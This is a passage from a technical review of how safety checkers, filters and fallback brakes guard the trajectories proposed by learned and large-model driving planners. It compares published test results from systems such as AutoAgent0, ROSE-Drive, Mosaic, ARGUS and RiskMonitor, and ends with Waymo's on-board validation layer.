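Overall scores rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points because the cars made more progress, but the time-to-collision score fell for every planner. On the benchmark's second version, time-to-collision scores hardly changed. DriveVer takes 80 milliseconds per plan and sends the altered plan to the controller without testing it again, so it could improve a planner's output but not replace a checker.

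### Telling the model what was wrong

The 2023 study *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* is an early example of asking the model again after a rejection. When the predictive controller found no safe way to drive in the lane that GPT-4 had picked, software reported this to GPT-4 as text, and GPT-4 chose again. Having GPT-4 pick the lane first made the controller's search easier, because the controller no longer had to compare lanes while it calculated the motion.

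If the new choice also failed, the car stayed in its lane and braked at

(v_e² − v_l²) / (2 × (d − ε))

where v_e and v_l are the speeds of the ego vehicle and the car ahead, d is the lowest estimate of the gap and ε is a margin. In the running example, where the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s and the car 40 m ahead at 15 m/s, a margin of 5 m gives 2.5 m/s². The formula ignores any car behind.

The study's 1,500 collision-free control steps came from only five runs. A system that crashed in 45% of its runs would still complete five without a crash about one time in 20. The comparison system crashed in four of its five runs, so the new system was probably better. But the two systems also used different controllers, so the comparison does not show how much the text feedback contributed.

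GPT-4's answers and the controller's calculations took 1.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 34 m. In the running example, the ego vehicle can hold its speed for only about 0.2 seconds before it must brake, given that the car ahead might brake hard. It should start braking immediately and query GPT-4 while it slows. Braking at 4 m/s², it matches the speed of the car ahead after 1.25 seconds, 37 m behind it. RSS requires only 26 m at that speed under the earlier assumptions, so the ego vehicle can follow until the answer arrives.

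### AutoAgent0: a large model that plans the recovery

*AutoAgent0* reverses the usual roles. A smaller learned planner drives, and a large vision-language model helps when a rule-based verifier has rejected all of that planner's proposals. The results therefore measure how well a large model can rescue another planner, not how well a checker guards a large model. The verifier calculates

score = C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

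- C is 0 if the verifier predicts a collision, and otherwise 1.
- D is 1 on a driving or parking lane, 0.5 on the shoulder and 0 off the road.
- P is 0 if the time-to-collision test fails because of a pedestrian, and otherwise 1.
- T is the result of the time-to-collision test, E measures progress, and L is 1 if the plan ends near the centre of a lane.

A plan must score at least 0.43 to pass, so it fails if two of the three terms in brackets are zero, which limits its score to 5/12 (0.417). But a plan that fails the time-to-collision test only because of another car can score 7/12 (0.58) and pass. The proposal to hold 20 m/s in the running example would get the full score, because the cars would still be 20 m apart at the end of a four-second plan. The verifier would reject it only in a later cycle, when the gap had shrunk. In the main configuration, the road and lane tests also check only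 the plan's end point, so a plan that crosses a pavement on the way could pass them.

The team tried six thresholds on 34 simulated routes, four of which appear here.

| Threshold | Successful routes | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.6% | 6 | 4 |
| 0.43 | 88.2% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.60 | 76.5% | 1 | 8 |
| 0.84 | 64.7% | 0 | 12 |

The strictest setting prevented every collision but left about a third of the cars stuck. The exact value of 0.43 matters less than it appears to in the table, because thresholds of 0.40 and 0.45 led to four and five collisions, and differences this small could be chance.

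After a rejection, recovery proceeds as follows:

1. The large model receives front-camera images, the route instruction, the reason for the rejection and a list of available manoeuvres. The full library has 15, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing, passing an obstacle on either side and a three-point turn.
2. It names up to five suitable manoeuvres with probabilities.
3. Ordinary software generates versions with different speeds and sideways distances, and the verifier scores them.
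4. The car executes the best version that passes. If none does, the model receives the reasons and chooses again, up to three times in total.
5. If there is still no acceptable plan, the car brakes. This braking does not have to pass the verifier.

The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes, half of which contain unusual hazards. The next table shows the results of adding the system's parts one at a time to the SparseDriveV2 planner, with Claude Opus 5 as the large model.

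| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking after a rejection | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a corrected list of objects as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with a perfect list of objects | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Blocking bad plans and braking removed almost four-fifths of the collisions but did not help the car finish its route. Recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate but almost tripled the number of collisions compared with braking, because a car that moves around an obstacle can hit something. Whether the higher success rate justifies the extra collisions depends on what the car would hit and how dangerous it is to stay stopped.

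The choice of manoeuvre has a large effect on the success rate. When software picked at random from the available manoeuvres, the rate was 73.0%, slightly below braking alone, and collisions rose to 0.210 per route. Three attempts by the large model without feedback gave 77.3%, compared with 83.4% when it was told why its earlier choices had failed. The version with feedback also barred the model from repeating the rejected type of manoeuvre, so the explanations may account for only part of the gain.

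UniAD's success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0%, while that of BridgeDrive, a stronger planner, rose from 85.0% to 90.3%. In another simulator, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, but its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

The simulator was paused while the large model planned a recovery, which typically took 4.18 seconds. A real car at 20 m/s would travel about 84 m in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the tests therefore do not demonstrate real-time protection. The tests are more relevant to a car that has already stopped behind an obstacle than to one approaching it at speed.

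### Changing the plan as little as possible

A filter can also correct the model's command instead of discarding it. Engineers often build such filters with a control barrier function, written h(x), which is positive when the car's state x is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter looks for the command u that solves

minimise (u − u_model)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

The first line keeps the new command as close as possible to the model's command, u_model. The second limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. This limit tightens towards the edge, where h must not shrink at all. The number γ determines how early the filter intervenes. If the model's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

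For example, let h be the gap d minus the distance that the ego vehicle covers in two seconds. If the command is an acceleration a, and the cars travel at 20 and 15 m/s, a value of 0.5 per second for γ gives

15 − 20 − 2a ≥ −0.5 × (d − 40)

The model's command is to hold speed, so u_model is zero.

| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration | Filter's command |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.5 m/s² | Hold speed |
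| 50 m | 0 m/s² | Hold speed |
| 45 m | −1.25 m/s² | Brake at 1.25 m/s² |
| 40 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brake at 2.5 m/s² |

The filter brakes gently at first and harder as the gap shrinks, whereas a checker with a single limit would switch from full acceptance to rejection. With one command and one condition, a single formula gives the command in almost no time. With steering and several road users, a solver has to find the command, but the problem is still small.

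If the condition holds at every moment, a car that starts in the safe region never leaves it. This guarantee holds only if the car can always carry out a command that meets the condition. Suppose the car ahead hits a lorry and stops instantly while the gap is 40 m. The formula then requires braking at 10 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can supply. The filter has no solution, even though the ego vehicle could stop in 25 m by braking at 8 m/s². The filter therefore needs a fallback for such cases.

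A small correction may also keep the car safe but prevent it from finishing its route. If the model repeatedly proposes driving through a blocked lane, a filter that can change only the speed will stop the car and leave it there. *AutoAgent0* tested a related method that looks several steps ahead and adjusts the speed along the planned path. On 160 of the Fail2Drive routes, with one run each, this method lowered SparseDriveV2's success rate from 63.8% to 48.8%. A version that could also steer reached 56.3%, a brake based on the RSS distance reached 55.6%, and *AutoAgent0* itself reached 83.8%.

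This comparison put the simpler methods at a disadvantage, because each could replace the original plan only if its correction scored higher with the verifier. A safety rule should be able to override a plan without meeting that condition. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS rule required braking, but the original plan scored higher, so the car kept driving and crashed.

### ROSE-Drive: replacing only part of the plan

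*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides driving into navigation, steering and speed, and lets different programs control each. During a merge, for example, the driving model can keep steering while a conventional planner sets the speed. The paper calls such planners skills and groups them into four families, which deal with other traffic, obstacles, traffic rules and route guidance.

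Every quarter of a second of simulated time, a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, uses recent camera images to propose tasks such as passing a parked lorry. The system admits a task if it can match the proposal to observed objects, a skill suits the situation, and no other task is using the same controls. It has no pass mark like *AutoAgent0*'s 0.43. A separate safety filter tests the final command and can brake or limit the speed. Many interventions therefore begin before any plan has been rejected.

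An admitted task continues until the car has completed it, even if the vision-language model stops proposing it. In one test, the model stopped proposing to pass an obstacle while the car was still 2.63 m to the side of its original lane. The task stayed active and returned the car to that lane.

Huang and colleagues tested ROSE-Drive with four driving models, including AutoMoT, a vision-language-action model. They separated the routes they had used to develop the system from those they had held back. The table shows AutoMoT's success rate with and without ROSE-Drive.

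| Benchmark | Development routes | Held-back routes |
|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive 0.0.3 | 45.1% → 91.5% | 93.5% → 93.5% |
| Bench2Drive 0.0.4 | 48.3% → 88.3% | 73.1% → 95.0% |
| Fail2Drive | 54.4% → 77.9% | 68.9% → 94.7% |

The second and third rows show large gains on held-back routes, which is good evidence that the skills work beyond the scenes used to develop them. The first row shows no such gain, but AutoMoT already succeeded on most of those routes. On Longest6, a benchmark the team never used for development, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52 out of 100.

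The team also tested the system with parts switched off on 62 routes from Bench2Drive 0.0.3, including 18 that they had added because AutoMoT did badly there. AutoMoT alone succeeded on 39 routes, and adding extra perception and the safety filter raised this only to 41. The car also succeeded on 41 when an active skill took over steering, speed and navigation. The full system, which combines the model's steering with a skill's speed control, succeeded on 60. Much of the benefit came from this combination rather than from blocking bad commands.

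With AutoMoT, the system typically needed 107 milliseconds per control step on a fast graphics card, but the slowest tenth of steps took at least 340 milliseconds. As in the *AutoAgent0* tests, the simulator waited for the software, so these delays did not affect the driving results.

### When the fallback is to brake

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8.0 m/s², the deceleration Le Large and colleagues chose for their emergency stop, and about 49 m at the comfort limit of 4.05 m/s². If a stationary car is 40 m ahead, the emergency stop leaves 15 m to spare, but braking at the comfort limit ends in a crash at 31 km/h. A reaction time of half a second would add 10 m to both stopping distances.

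With the earlier tyre grip values, the shortest stop from this speed is about 41 m on wet asphalt and 100 m on packed snow. A fallback that assumes braking at 8.0 m/s² everywhere would start braking too late on both surfaces.

Stopping can itself be dangerous, because a stationary car on a motorway, a level crossing or a blind bend is an obstacle to everyone else. A car using the oncoming lane to pass a parked lorry is usually safer completing the manoeuvre or dropping back than stopping there.

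Huang and colleagues treat manoeuvres that have begun differently from those that have not. A car waiting to merge keeps waiting if it finds no safe gap. Once it has started to merge, the system compares several ways out and puts avoiding collisions ahead of comfort. Provably safe designs attach a tested fail-safe ending to every plan before the car starts to follow it, so the car does not have to choose a way out in an emergency.

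### Returning control to the model

If the same limit starts and ends an intervention, the car can switch rapidly between braking and following the model's plan. Suppose it brakes whenever the gap is below 51 m and returns control to the model at 51 m. The model speeds up again, the gap falls to 50.9 m, and the car brakes again. One remedy is to require a larger gap for returning control than for taking it away. Another is to wait for several consecutive safe readings. The RSS brake in *AutoAgent0*'s comparison released only after three.

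Waiting to intervene is riskier. Another monitor in that comparison acted only after three consecutive warnings. In one scene it gave fewer than three in a row, so it did not act and the car hit a pedestrian. It makes sense to intervene at the first credible warning and to return control slowly.

ROSE-Drive uses similar timers when it switches between two programs that follow the planned path. It switches to the second program after the tracking error has been above a limit for 0.3 seconds, and switches back after the error has been below half that limit for 0.5 seconds. The second program can run for at most 3 seconds at a time and must then pause for at least 1 second.

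After a merge or a crossing, the system returns control to the driving model only once the car has left the area of conflict and the way ahead would stay clear for two seconds whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. The car must also have a sufficient RSS distance to the vehicles in front and behind. With the system's values, the car in the running example would need a gap of 49.8 m in front, so at 40 m the skill would keep control.

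The model then drives for a trial period of up to two seconds, during which the skill can take over again. The trial succeeds if the car moves forward or has a visible reason to wait. The full system succeeded on 60 of the 62 routes and had no collisions with vehicles. Without the checks and the trial, it succeeded on 55 and had four such collisions. Each version drove each route only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

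These precautions matter because an intervention can leave the car in a state that was rare in the model's training data, such as stopped at an angle between two lanes. The model may then produce another bad plan and trigger another intervention. In one of Huang and colleagues' merges, the skill had brought the car to 10.9 m/s, above the model's configured top speed of 9.7 m/s. The model responded with a plan to brake fully in moving traffic. The skill kept control, and the checks passed 0.4 seconds later.

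Braking to a standstill can cause a similar problem. The large models that Bao and colleagues tested often failed to move off from a standstill under greedy decoding, even in ordinary traffic. If a fallback stops the car, such a model may therefore leave it stopped after the danger has passed.

*AutoAgent0* counted a recovery as successful if the car completed an approved manoeuvre and the normal planner then drove for five seconds without another rejection. With Claude Opus 5 choosing the manoeuvres, 67.4% of recoveries with a known outcome succeeded. The paper suggests training planners on data from such interventions, which would make these states more familiar to them, but it does not test this.

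## How many unsafe plans checkers catch in tests

Many published tests report only the number of crashes. If a car crashes less often with a checker, that number does not show whether this is because the checker recognises unsafe plans, because the fallback is good, or because the car brakes so often that it hardly moves.

### What a fair test needs

The labels "safe" and "unsafe" have to come from a source other than the checker, such as human annotators or a simulator that executes each plan. If the checker supplies the labels, every plan it accepts counts as safe, as with *SanDRA*'s 99.8% pass rate. With independent labels, testers can count missed detections and false alarms. Many papers use these counts to calculate recall, the share of unsafe plans that the checker rejects, and precision, the share of its rejections that are correct.

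A stricter standard that Or proposes counts an acceptance as a failure if the action is unsafe or the evidence was too weak to justify it. Under this standard, a checker fails if it accepts a plan while mud covers its camera, even if the road turns out to be clear. To apply it, testers would have to label the evidence as well as the plan.

Warning time matters because a correct alarm can come too late. In the running example, the ego vehicle closes on the car ahead at 5 m/s. Half a second before contact, the gap is 2.5 m, but the ego vehicle, braking at 4 m/s², needs a gap of 3.1 m to slow to the other car's speed. An alarm at that moment would count as a detection even though the cars would still collide.

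Finally, the same planner has to drive the same routes with and without the checker. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a robot arm and also reports a "safe-success rate", the share of runs in which the robot completes its task without a collision. A checker cannot raise this rate by keeping the robot still.

### Mosaic with and without its checker

Le Large and colleagues ran an ablation on their system, Mosaic, removing one part of it to measure what that part contributes. Mosaic chooses between a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, and a learned planner, a version of FlowDrive with extra processing of its output. Neither planner is a language model. The test covered 1,118 nuPlan scenarios in which the simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle.

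Mosaic's checker predicts that other road users will keep their velocity. It rejects a plan if the car would cause a collision within two seconds. If both planners' plans fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8.0 m/s².

| Version | At-fault collisions | Scenarios with a score of zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own check | 25 | 35 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive with its own check | 25 | 32 | 92.96 |
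| Both planners, no check | 40 | 38 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with Mosaic's check | 17 | 28 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive with Mosaic's check | 15 | 23 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with Mosaic's check | 16 | 17 | 94.18 |

With both planners in use, the check reduced at-fault collisions from 40 to 16 (60%). Using two planners instead of one improved the average score but did not reduce collisions further.

Le Large and colleagues attribute the 60% to "verification alone", although the version without a check also had no emergency stop. The comparison with the planners' own checks also mixes two changes. Those checks worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s², while Mosaic's check works at every speed and brakes about twice as hard. Either difference could explain the drop from 25 collisions to about 16.

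The stronger brake probably matters at higher speeds. A check that looks two seconds ahead first reacts to a stationary obstacle at a distance of 2v, where v is the car's speed. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it can stop in time only if v is at most 4b. That limit is 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) with the weaker brake and 32 m/s (115 km/h) with the stronger one.

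PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive in 0.37%. They failed together in 197 of 166,806 steps, or 0.12%. If their failures had been unrelated, this would have happened in about three steps. The planners therefore tend to fail in the same situations, which limits how often one can serve as a backup for the other. In one scene, a car turned left across the ego vehicle's path and both planners proposed almost the same unsafe trajectory. The checker rejected both trajectories, and the ego vehicle braked instead of crashing as it did without the check.

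The team inspected the 16 remaining collisions and gave these causes:

| Cause | Collisions |
|---|---|
| The scenario began in, or just before, an unavoidable collision | 5 |
| The recording contained nonexistent or unstable objects | 5 |
| The constant-velocity forecast was wrong, or perception was noisy | 4 |
| The other vehicle caused the collision | 2 |

By this account, a better checker might have prevented only four of the 16 collisions with the check. If the other 12 also occurred without it, excluding them leaves 28 collisions without the check and four with it, a reduction of 86%. But the team was judging its own system, and it did not report inspecting the 40 collisions without the check in the same way.

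The study doesn't report how many of the 197 emergency stops were necessary. Average scores rose slightly when Mosaic's check replaced each planner's own, so false alarms cannot have lowered the scores much in this test. But the scores would miss one of the main dangers of an unnecessary stop, a rear-end collision, because nuPlan doesn't count it against the ego vehicle when a moving car hits it from behind.

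### ARGUS on three learned planners

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) tested a checker that has a more elaborate fallback. The tests used three learned planners, TCP, UniAD and VAD, which turn camera images directly into a trajectory. None of them is a large model.

The checker builds its own list of objects from the cameras and predicts their motion over the next three seconds. It gradually enlarges the outlines of other vehicles over that period, up to twice their size, to allow for growing prediction errors. It records a collision hazard if the outlines touch and the predicted contact is no later than in the previous frame. The second condition avoids flagging a plan that is already moving the car out of danger. The checker also flags missed stop signals and a car standing still without a reason.

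In the main setting, the fallback takes over when four of the last five frames contain a collision or stop-signal hazard. It plans a path around stationary obstacles and sets its speed by the most restrictive hazard ahead. The learned planner regains control after 20 frames (one second) without a hazard.

The table gives results for 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark.

| Planner | Collisions per km, alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and a perfect object list | Successful routes, alone and with ARGUS |
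|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 | 14.55% → 32.73% |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 | 14.09% → 39.55% |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 | 17.27% → 39.09% |

ARGUS cut the collision rate by 51% on this benchmark, but the remaining rate of about four or five collisions per kilometre is still extremely high. Giving ARGUS a perfect object list reduced collisions only slightly further, so most of the remaining ones must have causes other than errors in that list, such as wrong forecasts or a poor response by the fallback. The paper's headline figure, that ARGUS prevents 64.38% of violations, averages the reductions in collisions, missed stop signals and stalls over two benchmarks.

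A smaller test on ten routes shows that an alarm prevents a crash only if the fallback responds to the right hazard. Wang and colleagues kept the checker but replaced the fallback with a basic car-following formula that accounts only for the nearest vehicle ahead. With UniAD, the car then had 12.32 collisions per kilometre, compared with none under the full fallback. With TCP, it had 5.62, compared with 1.00.

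The fallback's formula also uses a braking value of 20 m/s², more than twice what tyres can supply on dry asphalt. A higher value makes the fallback brake later, so a real car with this setting could start braking too late. The paper's proof that the fallback never hits a vehicle ahead requires an accurate model of the car's motion.

### Can a prevented crash count as a correct alarm?

Wang and colleagues report a precision of 0.639 and a recall of 0.942, averaged over the three planners. Roughly a third of takeovers were therefore unnecessary, and a takeover preceded about 94% of violations.

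In these figures, a takeover counts as necessary if a violation follows within three seconds, and as a false alarm otherwise. But a successful takeover prevents the violation, so this rule would count it as a false alarm. The rule makes sense if the checker only records its decisions while the learned planner keeps driving, but the paper's description of it does not mention this setup.

The team also varied how many recent frames had to show a hazard before the fallback took over, using UniAD on ten routes.

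| Hazard frames required | Precision | Recall | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.300 | 1.000 | 30% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 60% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 20% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 20% |

Waiting for more evidence reduced false alarms at first, then caused missed detections. The best setting is uncertain because the fractions are all consistent with a total of only six violations, so one detection more or fewer would change recall by about 17 percentage points.

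The checker took 365 milliseconds on average to process a frame, almost all of it spent building the object list. Waiting for four frames in a row would take about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 29 m. When the simulator supplied the objects, the checker took only 4 milliseconds, so faster perception would remove most of the delay.

### A monitor that learns to predict collisions

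*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RiskMonitor, a small neural network trained to estimate the risk that a plan will end in a collision. It uses a learned planner's internal data about its own plan and about other road users. The stronger of two versions also uses the distances between the planned path and the planner's predicted path for each road user. RiskMonitor outputs one risk value for the next three seconds and raises an alarm if the value exceeds a set threshold.

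The team compared the checker with a simple rule that raises an alarm if the plan comes too close to the planner's own predictions of other traffic. They tested four learned planners on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They counted a plan as unsafe if it came within a metre of where a road user actually went. By this definition, 7% to 8% of the plans were unsafe.

One dangerous situation usually produces a series of unsafe plans, so counting each plan separately would overstate the evidence. Xiong and colleagues therefore grouped consecutive unsafe plans into episodes and did the same for alarms. The table shows the share of dangerous episodes that each method detected at two false-alarm rates.

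| Planner | RiskMonitor, one false alarm every 2 minutes | Rule, one every 2 minutes | RiskMonitor, one every 30 seconds | Rule, one every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53% | 39% | 84% | 75% |
| VAD | 34% | 31% | 71% | 48% |
| GenAD | 48% | 43% | 77% | 67% |
| SparseDrive | 54% | 44% | 73% | 70% |

RiskMonitor missed about half of the dangerous episodes even at a rate of one needless intervention every two minutes, which passengers would hardly tolerate. An alarm counted if it came between three seconds before an episode and the episode's end, so the table doesn't show how much warning the car would have had.

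The recordings cover 50 minutes of driving, which is too short to test whether a monitor's false alarm rate is acceptable. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in that time, its true rate could be as high as 3.6 an hour, at 95% confidence. Xiong and colleagues state that their results do not show that the monitor is ready for use on the road.

Between 11% and 21% of the unsafe plans involved an object that the planner had failed to detect. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe plans, RiskMonitor caught 79% of UniAD's unsafe plans that involved a detected object but only 18% of those that involved an undetected one. UniAD passes on only the objects it is tracking, so the monitor has little information about the rest. With VAD, the figures were 70% and 75%, respectively. A monitor that reads a planner's internal data can therefore miss dangers from objects the planner failed to detect,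 but how often this happens depends on the planner.

### Braking when the risk is high

Xiong and colleagues also let the monitor stop the car in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that uses real recordings to generate camera images of near-certain crashes. UniAD drove 1,000 runs with its own collision avoidance switched on. After an alarm, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² until the run ended.

| Type of hazard | UniAD alone: runs with a collision | With the simple rule | With RiskMonitor |
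|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Vehicle from the front | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The simple rule accounts for about three-quarters of the improvement. RiskMonitor's advantage over the rule comes mainly from frontal hazards, though more than half of those runs still ended in a collision. The weaker version of the monitor did better against these hazards, with collisions in 43.6% of runs. All the runs come from 14 recorded scenes, so the exact differences may not hold elsewhere.

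This test doesn't penalize false alarms, because every run contains a real danger and the car never has to drive on afterwards. At its braking thresholds, RiskMonitor flagged between 6% and 20% of the safe plans in the scenes used to choose those thresholds. Even 6% would mean a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds for a planner that produces ten plans a second. The rate might be lower on ordinary roads, where fewer safe plans are close to a danger, but the collision figures don't measure this.

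### Tests with large models

For large models, the closest comparisons leave out some of these measurements. The AutoMoT test reports how extra perception and a safety filter together affected route completion, but not the filter's error rates. Li and colleagues tested LMDrive with and without a time-to-collision brake and found that the brake made the driving worse. *Drive the Thoughts* reports its monitors' errors, but their alarms did not affect the driving.

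Other systems described as verifying plans have a different aim. The scoring network that Bao and colleagues use to choose among a large model's plans also works on models it was not trained on. A network trained on plans from Cosmos-Reason2 selected Qwen3-VL plans that were on average 1.75 m from the recorded drive, compared with 1.72 m for a network trained on Qwen3-VL's own plans. This is useful for replacing the model without retraining the scorer, but distance from a recorded drive does not measure safety. DriveVer, from He and colleagues, raised benchmark scores slightly but did not improve the time-to-collision score. The rule-based check in *AutoAgent0* prevented most collisions, but it checked plans from a smaller learned planner.

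*VLPSA* (2026), a closer parallel, adds a safety filter to a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm moving objects on a table. In one group of tasks, the filter lowered the overall success rate but almost doubled the share of tasks completed safely. Some tasks failed because the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Most of the benefit disappeared when the filter did not account for the object in the robot's hand.

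The results do not carry over directly to cars, because an arm can usually stop without danger and a car in traffic often cannot.

### When the checker and the benchmark use the same formula

A checker that uses the same formula as the benchmark can score well and still miss unsafe plans. Suppose independent experts label 100 plans as unsafe, and the formula flags 80 of them. In the other 20, the car passes a cyclist with a few centimetres to spare, which the formula allows because their outlines never touch. If the checker catches 76 of the 80, its detection rate on the benchmark is 95%, but it has caught only 76% of the plans the experts labelled unsafe. Better perception would not help it catch the other 20, because the formula counts them as safe.

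The test of Mosaic is partly circular, because Mosaic's check uses the same concept of an at-fault collision as nuPlan, and its method for choosing between planners follows nuPlan's scoring. However, Le Large and colleagues replaced the benchmark's pass-or-fail values with gradual ones, and their system has to rely on predictions of traffic. The drop from 40 to 16 collisions is therefore a real result within the simulator, but it shows little about dangers that nuPlan does not score.

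In *DriveReferee*, Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026) use the overlap deliberately. They argue that the rules for collisions and leaving the road are already known, and that a car on the road lacks only the information needed to apply them. Their system checks trajectories from a world-action model, which generates each trajectory with a video of the coming seconds. The system uses a front camera to predict two maps, one of the drivable area and one of the space that other vehicles will occupy. It then simulates the car's motion with the benchmark's vehicle model and tests the car's four corners and centre against the maps.

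If the planned trajectory breaks a rule or comes too close to breaking one, the model generates more trajectories. The system switches to one of these only if it is better than the original by a set margin. Otherwise it keeps the original, even if that one breaks a rule, because it has no fallback.

The study compares the fixed rule with a neural network trained on 66,385 labelled examples. Given the same predicted maps, the network did no better than the rule, which is good evidence that developers need not train a network for the geometric calculations. But the benchmark supplied both the network's training labels and the standard for judging the results, so the comparison could not show whether the rule itself misses dangerous plans. The system's score of 92.02 out of 100 on NAVSIM has the same limitation. NAVSIM also replays recorded traffic, which does not react if the ego vehicle does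 something unexpected.

A test is fully circular when the benchmark that scores the plan also selects it. *VeriDrive* (2026) points out that AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model, got its published NAVSIM score of 92.12 by generating six trajectories and letting an oracle choose the best. An oracle is a scorer with access to the correct answer, which no car has on the road. The result shows that a good plan was often among the six, but not that a checker in the car could have found it.

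### Why rare dangers lead to many false alarms

A checker with low error rates can still be wrong most of the times that it rejects a plan. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, and the checker catches 95% of the unsafe plans and rejects 0.1% of the safe ones. These are invented values. Out of a million plans, it would produce the following results:

| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
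|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe plans | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

About 95 of the 1,095 rejections are correct, a precision of 8.7%. At ten plans a second, a million plans take about 28 hours of driving, so the checker would make about 36 false rejections and 3.4 correct ones an hour. It would accept an unsafe plan about once every five and a half hours.

To get down to one false alarm an hour, the checker could reject at most one safe plan in 36,000. For comparison, Mosaic made an emergency stop in 0.12% of its time steps, or about 43 steps an hour at ten steps a second. Some of those stops prevented crashes, and the scenarios were harder than average driving, but the figure suggests that a false alarm rate of 0.1% is a plausible assumption.

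There would be fewer than 36 separate interruptions an hour, because successive plans are similar and a false alarm often lasts for several of them. If each false alarm lasted half a second, passengers would notice about seven an hour. This similarity also limits how much the checker can gain by requiring two alarms in a row, since a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one frame usually still looks like one a tenth of a second later. If errors on successive plans were unrelated, requiring two alarms would cut false alarms to about one in 28 hours.

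Precision therefore depends heavily on the share of unsafe plans in a test. If half of the million plans were unsafe, 99.9% of the same checker's rejections would be correct. Xiong and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. With the alarm threshold set to catch half of UniAD's unsafe plans, 95% of RiskMonitor's alarms were correct in the crash simulator, where half of the plans were unsafe, and 63% were correct on the recorded drives, where 8% were unsafe. Other differences between the two tests may have contributed to this gap.

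Rare dangers also make missed detections hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses fewer than one unsafe plan in 100, testers need it to catch about 300 unsafe plans without a miss. If one plan in 10,000 is unsafe, finding 300 takes about three million plans, or 83 hours of driving at ten plans per second. In practice it would take much longer, because the 300 plans have to come from separate dangerous situations. Testers can save time by measuring missed detections in scenes chosen for their danger, but they still need long ordinary drives to measure false alarms.

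## Checkers in commercial vehicles, and what regulators require

Research teams publish at least some of their checkers' errors. Car and robotaxi companies mostly describe their checkers in blog posts and product briefs, which contain claims about the design but few measurements.

The checker matters more when the driver supervises less. The engineering association SAE International grades automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver supervises and stays responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operating area, so nobody is there to correct a missed detection.

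### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a separate on-board validation layer that verifies the trajectories generated for its Level 4 robotaxis. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big for the car, and uses them to train smaller "student" models that run on board. One part of the system combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead when the lanes are clear. A decoder uses the output of both parts to generate the trajectories that the validation layer checks.

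Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, describes the layer as a separate, AI-based system that monitors every proposed trajectory. The layer tests each one against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo also considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so its own vision-language model only supplies hints about the scene. The layer therefore checks plans from a learned planner that a large model advises, rather than plans that come straight from a large model.

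A Simplex guard is trusted because it is simple enough to verify, a standard that is hard for an AI-based layer to meet. Engineers can verify a formula for stopping distance, but not a neural network's judgement of whether a manoeuvre is legal. Waymo may need AI to check compliance with some laws, since no short formula covers a police officer's hand signals. The post mentions fixed physical limits, reinforcement learning and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI", but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict.

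It is also unclear how independent the layer is. Waymo calls it independent, but the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer took its list of objects only from that decoder, it would miss any pedestrian the decoder missed, and Bansal and colleagues' rules for Synergistic Simplex would bar such an input. Waymo may give the layer other data, but neither post describes its inputs. Neither post explains what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory, for example whether it picks another or brakes.

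Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's on-board software, defended the design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He said that even the best models still hallucinate, and a car cannot reload and try again. Waymo had tried purely end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, and found they did not meet its safety standard. The argument about hallucination is sound regardless of who makes it, but Waymo has not described the tests behind its finding on end-to-end systems, and Axios points out that stricter standards would favour Waymo over newer rivals.

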